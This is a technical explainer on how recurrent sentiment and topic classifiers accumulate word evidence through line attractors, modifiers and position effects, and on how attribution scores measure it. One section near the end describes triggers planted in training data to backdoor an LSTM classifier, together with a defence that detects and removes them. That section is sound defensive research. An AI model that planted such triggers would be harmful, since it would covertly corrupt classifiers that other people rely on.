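This τ is the mode's time constant, in tokens. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest were faster. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that the average Yelp review is about 175 words long. After 175 tokens, 84% of a word's effect along the slowest mode remains, compared with 17% for a mode with a time constant of 100 and almost none for a mode with a time constant of 10. The first word of an average review can therefore count nearly as much as the last if its effect lies along the slowest mode.

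Among 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, the positive and negative words had input projections of opposite sign, and the neutral words had projections near zero. This held at fixed points all along the line. The direction r_1 also lay along this line, so an informative word moves the state from one fixed point to another.

In this approximation, each word has a nearly constant value that the network adds to its running total. A second "excellent" should count about as much as the first, unless the state has reached the end of the line it moves along. In the one-unit toy network, by contrast, the first "excellent" pushed the state almost to its ceiling, so a second could add little.

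Maheswaranathan and colleagues labeled words "positive" or "negative" by their coefficients in a logistic regression trained on word counts, rather than by a dictionary or human ratings. Their result therefore shows only that the LSTM and the logistic regression agree about which words are evidence.

Eleven of the twelve networks had the same arrangement of fixed points, eigenvectors and input projections. The exception was the plain network trained on Yelp, whose state had an unstable oscillation.

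### The limits of the linear approximation

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing the LSTM's actual next state with the one that the linear formula predicts from the nearest fixed point. The typical error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. A single word usually shifts the running total only slightly, so an error of this size could be as large as the word's effect.

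The errors also accumulate over many tokens, so the linearized LSTM diverges from the original and classifies text much less accurately. But a linear network trained from scratch is only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Linear accumulation is therefore nearly good enough for the task, and the linearized LSTM's poor accuracy must come from errors in the approximation.

The input projection explains well how words act on average. It is much less reliable for a single review, because adding up the projections of the review's words may give a different label from the LSTM's.

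The line need not match any single unit, but sometimes one unit carries most of the total. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. One unit, now widely known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether the review so far was favourable. A threshold on its final value labelled 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The network generated mostly positive reviews when they held the unit at 1 and mostly negative reviews when they held it at −1, so the unit affected the network's output as well as tracking sentiment.

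### More than two classes

When there are two classes, one number is enough to track the evidence. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied what happens with more than two classes. They began with an artificial language in which each class has one evidence word and every other word is the same neutral word. A phrase's label is the class whose evidence word occurs most often.

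With three classes, the network kept two totals rather than one for each class. More than 97% of the variance in the hidden states lay in a plane, where the states filled an equilateral triangle with one corner for each class. Each evidence word moved the state towards the corner for its class by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word hardly moved it.

Three classes need only two dimensions because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between the three totals matter, and only two of those differences are independent. In general, N classes need N − 1 numbers. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this for up to ten classes, finding more than 95% of the variance in N − 1 dimensions.

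They then trained networks on three of the four topics in AG News. The states again formed a rough triangle, less regular than the one from the artificial data, and the approximate fixed points formed a matching triangle. Only two modes lasted as long as a typical document, and both lay in the plane of the triangle. Most words had about as little effect as the neutral word in the artificial data, but a few moved the state far towards one corner, as "football" did towards Sports. When the networks were trained on all four topics, the states formed a tetrahedron.

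Predicting one to five stars involves five classes, which by the same reasoning could take up to four dimensions, but networks trained on Yelp star ratings had over 98% of their variance in two. One dimension roughly follows sentiment and the other intensity. "Horrible" therefore has a different effect from several uses of "poor", since repeating the weaker word does not make a review intense. Whether a word is evidence also depends on the labels, since "okay" pushes the state towards three stars here but would count as neutral in a classifier with two labels.

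A text may also carry several labels at once. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on Reddit comments that could express admiration, approval, both or neither. Each label was a separate yes-or-no decision, and the networks kept two totals instead of one.

### Why these words

If words occurred independently of one another once the label is fixed, the best possible classifier would be a running total. By Bayes' rule,

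```
ln [P(pos | text) / P(neg | text)] = ln [P(pos) / P(neg)] + Σ_t ln [p(x_t | pos) / p(x_t | neg)]
```

where p(x_t | pos) is the frequency of the word in positive texts. Each word adds a fixed amount, and a word that is equally common in both classes adds zero. Suppose the positive and negative halves of a training set have the same total number of words. If "superb" occurs 400 times in the positive half and 40 times in the negative half, each use adds ln 10, or 2.30. If "the" occurs 50,000 and 49,000 times, each use adds 0.02. One "superb" then counts for more than a hundred uses of "the".

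A few words dominate mainly because most words in a review, like "the", appear almost equally often in each class. Training gives large input projections to words whose frequency differs between the classes, and the line attractor preserves their effects until the end of the text.

Real words are not independent, so a trained network won't have exactly these weights. For example, if two words nearly always occur together, training can assign their combined weight to either one or split it between them.

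Aitken and colleagues tested the link between word counts and geometry directly. For each dataset, they counted how often each word occurs in each class and applied latent semantic analysis to the resulting table, which finds the few dimensions that account for most of the table's variation. For three-class AG News, the table had two main dimensions, and the positions of the classes in them matched the arrangement of the readout vectors in the trained network. For star ratings, two dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation, despite there being five classes.

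The counts also influence details that the number of classes leaves open. When Aitken and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights during four-class AG News training, the tetrahedron flattened into a square. Sports could then be opposite Business, Sci/Tech or World. It was opposite Business in 26 of 30 networks and opposite Sci/Tech in the other four. Similarly, in a separate word-count classifier, words that counted in favour of Sports tended to count against Business (correlation −0.81) and, less strongly, against Sci/Tech (−0.61). Most other pairs of topics had only a weak negative correlation.

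The artificial languages are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison with real datasets. Their words have no meaning apart from their counts in each class, but networks trained on them still learned to treat some words as evidence and others as neutral. The comparison with real datasets only shows that two patterns match, and it concerns the arrangement of the classes more than the weight of each word.

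### Words without relevant meaning

A classifier learns from how often each word appears in positive and negative training reviews, whether or not those counts reflect what the word means. If one widely hated film supplied many of the negative reviews, the name of its lead actor would become evidence that any review mentioning it is negative. The same could be true of "mall", the word near the top of Su's ranking for the water-heater review. Counting its occurrences in the positive and negative training reviews would show whether the network could have learned it as evidence from the data.

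*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the stricter view that no single word should carry information about the label if the aim is to test language understanding. This includes even "amazing", which a competent reader knows can occur in a negative review. The paper accepts that using the word makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose a word is equally common under both labels, but the person collecting the data rejects a fraction r of the examples that pair it with the negative label, and draws new ones instead. The proportion of the word's remaining examples that are positive is then

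```
P(pos | word) = 1 / (2 − r)
```

With r = 0.5, two thirds of the examples containing the word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way makes this correlation easier to detect but does not correct it.

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues used a standard test of proportions. If p̂ is the observed share of a word's n occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

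```
z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ (1 − p₀) / n)
```

With two equally common labels and a threshold of z = 5, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with the same label at least 75% of the time to be detected, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. The test can therefore detect common words with a slight imbalance and miss rarer words with a larger one.

They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Many words passed. "For" and "to" had the strongest association with the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest with entailment, although none of these words reveals anything about how the two sentences are related.

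Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single-word inputs and compared words with high and low z scores. The high-scoring words raised the average probability of their associated label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind, the effect was only 2.2 points. The experiment is good evidence that models learn these accidental cues, but a single word is far from normal text, so the results do not measure how much the cues matter in a full sentence. Both models were transformers, but training a recurrent classifier on data with the same counts would also reward learning the cues.

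A slight imbalance is unlikely to make one use of "to" decisive. If 52.5% of a word's occurrences are positive and the two classes are the same size, the Bayes formula gives the word a value of only 0.10, so 23 uses of it equal one use of "superb". A meaningless word can dominate a prediction on its own only if its imbalance is large. This is most likely for rare words, such as names, because a few texts are enough to create a large imbalance.

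### Short requests instead of reviews

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, applied the same methods to SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant. Each request has one of seven labels, such as playing music or getting the weather, and the labels are about equally common. The networks were small, and most had between 10 and 20 units.

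As the earlier account described, the states started near the centre and moved outwards as the network read a request, ending in seven clusters, each closely aligned with the readout vector of its label. But the number of dimensions was often below the six that Aitken and colleagues' rule predicts, and depended on the size of the network. For example, one GRU with 16 units needed only five.

Surprisingly, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found three to five separate stable fixed points rather than a continuous surface. They also found saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. The GRU with 16 units had only three stable points for seven labels, so if it ran without input until it settled at one of them, it could give at most three different answers. The network must therefore read out the state before it settles. This would work poorly for a review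 of 175 words, but it may be enough for a short request.

Part of the difference may also come from how the papers define a fixed point. Aitken and colleagues accepted points that barely move over the length of a document. All the points in their triangle moved by less than a tenth of the inverse document length per step, or about 0.003 for AG News, and they noted that some areas near the corners were slower than the rest. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used a criterion that works out at about 0.00014 per step, roughly twenty times stricter. Applying it to the AG News networks might leave only a few separate points near the corners.

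The number of stable points also varied between networks trained on the same data. This is hard to reconcile with *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, which reports that networks trained on the same task develop the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ. Line attractors are a common solution to tasks that require adding up evidence, but not the only possible one. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), ordinary training on an artificial task of this kind consistently produced lines of fixed points, but a search for different solutions found networks that did the task without following such lines.

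*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) extends earlier work to ATIS, a dataset of airline enquiries in which 74% of the examples are labelled "flight". A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of the test enquiries correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97 for "flight" but 0.00 for "meal", which had only six training examples. The final states for most of the rare labels overlapped in one dense region.

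The network also did poorly on the label for flight numbers, with an F1 score of only 0.40, though this score is uncertain because there were only eight test examples. The words in these enquiries moved the final states into a fairly distinct cluster, but the label's readout vector pointed in a rather different direction. This illustrates in a trained network why a large shift in the state doesn't guarantee an effect on the label.

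### Is it only counting?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks were "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used". Their accuracy figures show how well actual counting does on the same data:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
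| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On Yelp, the gated networks beat the bag of words by about two percentage points. On SST, the best of them leads by half a point, and on IMDB the bag of words beats all four networks. The plain network is behind on all three datasets.

These figures make the line attractor more believable, because a network that adds up word values should perform about as well as a model that does exactly that. But on these datasets a network gains very little from anything beyond counting, so it isn't surprising that training mostly produced counting. Training on a task where word order matters more could produce a different mechanism.

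The advantage on Yelp must come from something that a bag of words lacks, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected an unknown mechanism for handling negation. Aitken and colleagues found further evidence that word order matters. Their most accurate networks did worse when the words of reviews with five-star ratings were shuffled. When they increased the penalty on large weights, this difference in accuracy was the first thing to disappear. With much stronger penalties, the fixed points shrank from a plane to a line and then to a single point, with no mode that lasted as long as a review. The networks with a single fixed point still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how. Perhaps the last few words of a review are often enough to classify it.

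The penalty also affects how to interpret the main results. The star-rating networks behind those results had a stronger penalty than the order-sensitive ones, so they were closer to pure counters than the best networks available. The order-sensitive networks used more than two dimensions, but the top two were still nearly enough to separate the five ratings. Even these networks seem to rely mostly on the running total, with sensitivity to word order added to it.

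## Words that change the weight of other words, and the effect of position

If a classifier only kept a running total of evidence, shuffling the words of a review would leave its label almost unchanged, because the total does not depend on word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled Yelp test reviews and gave them to networks trained on unshuffled text. The gated networks lost about four percentage points of accuracy, while the plain network lost almost none. The gated networks must therefore use word order in a way that the line attractor, which only stores the total, cannot explain.

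Shuffling the words lowers the accuracy of the best network, a GRU, from 95.84% to about 92%, which is below the 93.57% of a bag of words. The shuffled text probably also misleads the GRU, because a "not" can land in front of an unrelated word.

For most texts, word order still makes no difference. In *Out of Order* (2020), a classifier based on the transformer RoBERTa kept 84.04% of its correct predictions on SST sentences after their words were shuffled. One word was often enough to predict a sentence's sentiment. The paper took sentences that the classifier also got right when shuffled and found the most important word in each using LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. If that word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and if it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. The minority of texts in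 which a word like "not" changes the meaning of its neighbours needs explaining.

### A toy language with "not" and "extremely"

To see how a network could handle such words, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made up a small language. Its evidence words, such as "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", have values from −2 to +2. An intensifier, "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and a negator, "not", reverses the sign of the next four. So "good" is worth +1, "extremely good" is worth +2, and "not good" and "not the the good" are each worth −1.

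They trained networks on random reviews of 50 words to output the correct running total after every word. A real classifier gets much less guidance, since a real review has only one label for the whole text.

The trained GRU again had a line attractor, and evidence words moved the state along it. The modifiers pushed the state off the line, and it stayed off for as long as the modifier applied, which was one token for "extremely" and four for "not".

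Being off the line matters because a word's effect depends on the state in which the network reads it. Write h_mod for the state just after a modifier. To first order, the next word x changes the logit by

```
wᵀ J_inp(h_mod) x
```

where J_inp is the input Jacobian, here taken at h_mod. Along the line attractor this matrix hardly changes, so each word has a nearly constant value. Away from the line it can be quite different. For the GRU, the product rule shows why:

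```
J_inp = diag(u_t) ∂h̃_t/∂x_t + diag(h̃_t − h_(t-1)) ∂u_t/∂x_t
```

The update gate u_t and the candidate h̃_t both depend on the old state h_(t-1), so changing that state can strengthen or weaken the response to a word. The second term also contains h_(t-1) directly and changes sign when h_(t-1) moves from one side of h̃_t to the other.

On average, the first-order formula gave 92% of the effect that the full network computed. Near the line, "extremely" deflected the state mostly along one mode that fades almost immediately, and "not" deflected it along a pair of oscillating modes. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the mechanism by removing those modes from the state, and the modifiers then no longer had any effect on a following "bad".

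### Finding the modifiers in a trained network

In real reviews nobody knows in advance which words a network treats as modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore searched for words that change the input Jacobian. Starting from a point h* on the line attractor of the GRU trained on Yelp, they fed in one word, x_mod, and computed

```
ΔJ = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*),    h_mod = F(h*, x_mod)
```

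They then computed the Frobenius norm of ΔJ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, for each of the 10,000 most common words. Most words had a small norm and a few had a very large one. They called every word with a norm above 0.1 a modifier, and they describe this threshold as arbitrary but not important to the results.

The list includes the expected "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Worst" is also an evidence word, so the two categories overlap. The norm also includes changes in the Jacobian that don't affect the readout, so a word with a large value may not change how other words contribute to the label.

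A second measure, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo call a barcode, includes the readout:

```
barcode(x) = wᵀ ΔJ x
```

This is the amount by which the modifier changes the effect of a following word x on the logit. The vocabulary had 90,000 words, so they computed it for only 200 of them, the 100 most positive and 100 most negative according to a separate bag-of-words classifier. The values for "the" are close to zero. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, while "not" does roughly the reverse. The amounts differ from word to word, so neither modifier multiplies every word's effect by a constant.

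### The modifier subspace

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states the network reaches just after each modifier and applied principal component analysis to them, leaving out the direction of the line attractor. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance. Negators lie in one part of the plane spanned by these directions, and intensifiers lie in another.

The plane does not show up in an analysis of all the hidden states. The top two directions of that analysis show the line attractor clearly but leave out the deflections that modifiers cause. Directions in which the state rarely moves can evidently still be important for the label.

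After a modifier the state returns to the line in about 5 to 10 tokens. The time constant averaged 2.6 tokens in the first direction of the plane and 4.3 in the second, which gives the following decay:

| Tokens after the modifier | Left in the first direction | Left in the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 4 | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo give the scope of a modifier as tens of tokens in one place and a few words in another. Their time constants support the shorter scope.

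The two directions change most words in similar ways, so they differ mainly in speed. But "stars" responds strongly to the first direction and not to the second. "Zero" and "five" push the state only in the first direction, which makes sense because they change the meaning of "stars" when it comes next and have little effect on the meaning of later words.

To test whether the network depends on this subspace, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed its top three directions from the hidden state at every token. The GRU still added up evidence, but its output for "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." was nearly the same as for the version without negation. On the whole test set, accuracy fell about as far as it did after shuffling. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

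This is the best evidence in the paper that modifiers account for the loss from shuffling. It isn't conclusive, because two losses of the same size could involve different reviews.

### Why the plain network fails

The plain network gave almost the same output for "awesome", "extremely awesome" and "not awesome", and had no clear modifier subspace. The LSTM and the update-gate network handled the phrases much as the GRU did, and the LSTM had a similar plane of negators and intensifiers.

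A plain recurrent network could, in principle, let one word reverse the effect of another. Its input Jacobian is diag(1 − h_t²) W, so the state affects a word's influence only through the slope of the tanh. That slope is never negative, so a single unit cannot reverse its response to a word, but two units together can. Suppose "good" adds 0.2 to the input of one unit and subtracts 0.1 from the input of another, and the readout sums the two units. When both slopes are near 1, "good" raises the logit by about 0.1. If "not" has already pushed the first unit close to 1, where the slope is nearly 0, "good" lowers the logit by about 0.1. Other units would have to cancel what the first unit's high value adds to the logit.

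Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that plain networks fail because they are hard to train, not because they lack the capacity. Judging by the example, this seems right, but they did not produce a plain network that succeeds.

### The first and last words of a review

Position can change a word's weight even without a modifier nearby. In this GRU, the initial state h_0 was a trained parameter rather than a vector of zeros, and training placed it far from the line attractor. Its barcode looks like that of "extremely". The network therefore starts each review as if it had just processed an intensifier, and it gives the first words extra weight until the state settles.

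When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier plane from h_0, test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.23 points, or 1,150 reviews. Removing a random plane did not affect accuracy.

The last words gain weight for a different reason. An evidence word shifts the logit more at first than in the long run, and the excess takes around 50 tokens to disappear, so words near the end still have part of it when the network produces the label. Two modes, with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens, carry most of the excess. After 20 tokens, 36% of the slower mode remains, and after 50 tokens, 8% remains, so the emphasis is mainly on the last 20 words or so.

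To let this excess fade, they added 50 padding tokens to the end of every review. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.2 points, or 1,000 reviews.

A net loss of 20 test reviews could easily be chance. If the padding changed 400 labels at random, a difference of 20 between gains and losses would be one standard deviation. The training figure is much harder to attribute to chance, since even 10,000 random changes would give a standard deviation of only 100. So the emphasis at the end probably helps, but very little. Its effect on individual words may still be large, because most reviews contain enough evidence on one side that reweighting a few words doesn't change the label.

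### When position matters more

Maini and colleagues found far larger position effects in bidirectional LSTMs trained on much less data. They trained networks on reviews surrounded by random Wikipedia sentences, which made up about two thirds of the text. Some of the networks used pooling, which combines the hidden states of all tokens instead of passing only the final ones to the classifier. Attention is one form of pooling, and max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each entry, is another. With 10,000 IMDB training reviews, the accuracies were:

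| Network | Review alone | Review at the right-hand end | Review in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 86.6% | 85.9% | 50.3% |
| Max-pooling | 87.8% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Attention | 89.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% |

The network without pooling did no better than guessing when there was filler on both sides of the review. The average review was 240 words long, so the network had to carry the evidence through about 240 tokens of filler in either direction. When the filler was on one side only, one of the network's two layers still finished reading next to the review, which was nearly enough to maintain accuracy.

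They also measured the effect of position in ordinary texts by replacing short runs of words with an "unknown word" token and recording the change in the network's confidence. Without pooling, words near both ends mattered most, even in texts of 50 to 60 words. Position made no clear difference in networks with pooling.

These results are consistent with the tiny losses in the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on about half a million reviews, and their interventions removed only the extra emphasis at the ends, whereas Maini and colleagues' networks had not learned to use the middle at all.

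Mamba models show a similar pattern in a recall task. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. The model recalled the statements at the beginning and end of the list best. A small set of channels whose state decays very slowly supported recall of the first statement. Setting the recurrence of those channels to zero while the model read that statement sharply reduced recall of it, but doing the same to randomly chosen channels made little difference.

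They also replaced one layer's usual zero initial state with random values, which improved recall in the middle and flattened the curve. As in the GRU, the state before the first word affected how much the position of later words mattered. But recalling a name is a different task from adding up evidence, so we can infer little from this result about how a Mamba classifier would weight the words of a review.

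### A bag of words with modifiers

If modifiers and position explain what gated networks gain from word order, adding them to a bag of words should recover most of the gain. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built such a model. In an ordinary bag of words, each word x_t adds a fixed weight β(x_t) to the logit. In the extended model it adds

```
β(x_t) + Σ_m α_m exp(−k_m / τ_m) β_mod(x_t)
```

where the sum runs over the modifiers m that came before, k_m is the number of tokens since modifier m, α_m is the modifier's strength and τ_m its time constant. In the simplest version β_mod is the same as β, so a modifier only scales the usual weights. In the stronger version the model learns separate weights for modified words, so "not" can change "great" and "terrible" by unrelated amounts. It uses 400 modifiers and three sets of these weights, because three terms of this kind reproduced 98% of the variation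 in the GRU's input Jacobian across modifiers. For position, the model treats the beginning and end of the text as two more modifiers.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With position, usual weights | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With position, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, usual weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
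| With both, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Plain network | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full model closes 2.06 points of the 2.27-point gap between the bag of words and the GRU, or about 90%, and even beats the LSTM. Modifiers account for most of this gain, and adding position to them contributes only 0.23 points.

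The pattern is less clear on IMDB, where the GRU is barely better than a bag of words. The extended model beats the GRU by more than a point, so there is no gap for modifiers to explain. The LSTM is the best model on IMDB, and the extended model covers only 60% of its lead over the bag of words. The LSTM is also the weakest of the three gated networks on Yelp, so a lead on one dataset doesn't show which architecture handles context best.

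Equal accuracy also does not prove that the GRU works like the extended model. The experiments that removed the modifier subspace are stronger evidence for that.

*Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) also suggests that the useful part of word order is local. It compares an LSTM with models that only combine word vectors. Averaging all the vectors in a text reached 93.59% accuracy on Yelp, against 94.74% for the LSTM. Averaging within short windows of neighbouring words, then taking the largest value of each entry over all windows, reached 95.81%. Within a window, "not really good" and "really not good" have the same average, so much of the gain must come from knowing which words are close together.

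On AG News topic classification, the plain average already beat the LSTM, 91.71% to 86.06%. The LSTM figures come from older work and may reflect weaker training, but the difference between tasks fits Aitken and colleagues' finding that evidence words in topic classifiers have about the same effect whatever state the network is in.

### What modifiers do to word scores

Modifiers make it hard to give each word a single number. In the toy language the empty text has a total of 0, "not" alone 0, "good" alone +1 and "not good" −1. These four totals are enough to compute several scores for the two words:

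| Score | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect (deletion) | −2 | −1 |
| Share, credited in reading order | 0 | −1 |
| Share, averaged over both orders | −1 | 0 |
| Share, with "good" keeping its usual value | −2 | +1 |

Each pair of shares adds up to the correct total of −1, but "good" counts as negative, neutral or positive depending on the split, and "not" is either irrelevant or the most important word in the phrase. No split fixes this, because the −2 that turns "good" into "not good" comes from the two words together. Some methods therefore score whole phrases.

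Averaging over many texts hides the influence of modifiers even more. Deleting "extremely" from "extremely good" lowers the total by 1, and deleting it from "extremely bad" raises the total by 1. If the two phrases are equally common, the average effect of removing "extremely" is zero, the same as for "the". A ranking of words by their average effect on the positive class would therefore place "extremely" among the words with no influence.

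Scoring every pair of words would avoid this, but a review of 175 words has 15,225 pairs. The time constants are short, though, and if the effect of modifiers in the GRU has mostly worn off after ten tokens, it is enough to score each word with the ten that follow it, which leaves about 1,700 pairs.

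## Scores read from inside the network: state movement and attention weights

Scoring 1,700 pairs of words in one review by deletion would take 1,700 extra runs of the network. One ordinary run already produces a hidden state after every token and, in a network with attention, a weight for every token. Scores built from these numbers are appealing largely because they require almost no extra computation.

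### Movement towards the final state

The simplest such score is state movement itself, or the step score:

```
step(t) = ‖h_t − h_(t-1)‖
```

Su's score for progress towards the final state is:

```
su(t) = ‖h_T − h_(t-1)‖ − ‖h_T − h_t‖
```

When one adds up Su's scores over a text, every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves

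```
Σ_t su(t) = ‖h_T − h_0‖ − ‖h_T − h_T‖ = ‖h_T − h_0‖
```

If h_0 is zero, the total is the length of h_T. Su suggests dividing by that length, which makes the scores add up to 1, as they did for the water-heater review. Step scores add up to the length of the path the state takes, which is usually longer than the straight line from start to finish.

A step cannot change the distance to any point by more than the step's length, so Su's score lies between minus the step score and plus the step score. The last token always receives its full step score because its step ends at the final state, so it can never score below zero, even if it is irrelevant. This may be why the final full stop of the water-heater review scored higher than "five stars".

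For the review "superb cast yet dull", with the gates and writes assumed earlier, the two scores are:

| Word | Hidden state | Distance to final state | Step score | Su's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.195 | | |
| superb | 0.716 | 0.911 | 0.716 | −0.716 |
| cast | 0.704 | 0.899 | 0.012 | +0.012 |
| yet | 0.684 | 0.879 | 0.019 | +0.019 |
| dull | −0.195 | 0 | 0.879 | +0.879 |

"Superb" scores negative because the state starts only 0.195 from its final value, and "superb" moves it away from that value. Su interprets a negative score as an adverse effect on the classification. That interpretation is correct here, since "superb" favours the positive label and the network predicted the negative one.

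The small positive scores of "cast" and "yet" are more misleading. Both words added positive amounts to the cell state, which favour the positive label. But the forget gates removed more than the words added, so the state fell towards its final value, and Su's score attributes this fall to the words.

Both scores for "dull" include its erasing of earlier praise as well as what it writes to the state, whereas the unrolled sum left out the erasing. But neither score would show that "yet" had lowered the forget gate at "dull", because "yet" moved the state by only 0.019. When a word changes how the network processes the next word, most of its effect appears in the next word's step.

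### Movement that does not change the label

Neither score uses the readout. Suppose a state has two units and the readout is (1, 0), so the logit is the state's first entry. The first word moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0), and the second and last word moves it to (0.3, 0.4). The logit is 0.3, all of it from the first word, but the step scores are 0.3 and 0.4. Su's scores are even further off, at 0.1 and 0.4, because the first word moves the state at an angle to the straight line between start and finish.

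One could measure only the movement along the readout, w · (h_t − h_(t-1)). This would exclude the second word, but also a "not" that pushes the state off the line attractor without yet changing the logit. Movement perpendicular to w can be irrelevant or can change how later words count, and its size does not show which.

### Repeated words and detours

Su observed that when a sentiment word appears several times, the later occurrences generally score lower. In a complaint that uses "bad" three times, the scores are 0.359, 0.200 and −0.051. In a sentence with three uses of "happy", they are 0.275, 0.206 and 0.093. The pattern has exceptions, such as a review in which "good" scores 0.181, then 0.200, then 0.089.

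Su's explanation is that the earlier occurrences have already determined the classification. Another example in the post suggests a simpler explanation. A complaint about an installation service ends with six exclamation marks, the first separated from the rest by the word for "negative review". Their scores are 0.115, 0.100, 0.086, 0.075, 0.065 and 0.056, each about 13% lower than the one before. The scores would fall this way if the state covered a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to a resting point at every token, whether or not the label was already determined.

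A lower score for a repeated word does not mean that deleting it would matter less, as the toy text "excellent excellent" illustrates.

The words for "negative review" and "annoying" in that complaint both score exactly zero, which is implausible for a trained sentiment classifier. They were probably missing from the network's vocabulary, so the layer skipped them. A score of exactly zero is a reason to check the vocabulary before concluding anything about the word.

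Su's score can also be high for a word that moves the state back after an earlier word pushed it away from its final position. In a favourable review of a water heater, "quite fast" has the second-highest score, 0.243, and the token just before it, "heating", has the lowest, −0.255. Together they bring the state no closer to its final position. "Quite fast" may still be evidence, but its high score depends on how far "heating" had pushed the state away. In a yogurt review, the word of praise "great" misleadingly receives the lowest score in the text, −0.107.

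### Finding planted words in training data

State movement has been most useful for finding words whose influence is abnormally large. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a trigger, a phrase that makes the trained classifier assign a particular label to any text containing it. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, Chen and Dai (2020) developed a defence that finds such phrases and removes the tampered documents. The defender needs the trained network and its training data, but doesn't need any data known to be clean or any knowledge of the trigger or its label.

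The method scores each word with a sum of two state changes:

```
f(t) = max |h_t − h_(t-1)| + max |h_T − h_T(without token t)|
```

Each maximum is over the entries of the vector. The first term is a step score that uses only the unit that changed most. The second term is the change in the last hidden state when the network reads the document without the word, so computing it requires an extra run per word.

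A large score in one document is weak evidence, because ordinary sentiment words also move the state. Chen and Dai therefore pool the scores over the whole training set. They keep the five highest-scoring words of each document and group them by word and document label. For each group they record the number of documents, num, and the average score. They then rank the groups by

```
g = (average f) · log10(num) · log10(s / num),    s = (0.1 n)²
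```

where n is the number of training documents. The two logarithms favour words that turn up in a moderate number of documents. With 25,000 documents, their product is 0 for a word found once, 5.8 for ten documents, and 11.5 at its peak of 2,500. This keeps a rare word with one freak score from reaching the top. The defender removes every document that has the top-ranked word among its five, then trains a new network on the rest.

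Chen and Dai tested the method on 24 tampered training sets, six each from IMDB, DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories), 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 subjects) and Reuters news. The method removed between 91.8% and 100% of the tampered documents in each set, and at least 90% of the documents it removed were tampered. After retraining, the trigger still led to the planted label in up to 14.7% of IMDB test cases. But an untampered network mislabels about 13% of IMDB reviews, so probably little of the planted behaviour remained.

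The method always removes some documents, even from clean data. On the four clean training sets, it discarded between 0.9% (IMDB) and 6.9% (DBpedia) of documents. Accuracy fell most on 20 Newsgroups, from 81.6% to 78.6%. The method also assumes a single trigger, since it acts only on the top-ranked word.

These results show that state changes can reveal a word that overrides the rest of the text in many documents with the same label. They are much weaker evidence that the step score correctly ranks ordinary words within one review. Chen and Dai added the step and deletion terms together, so we can't tell how well the step score would have done alone.

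### An influence score for Mamba

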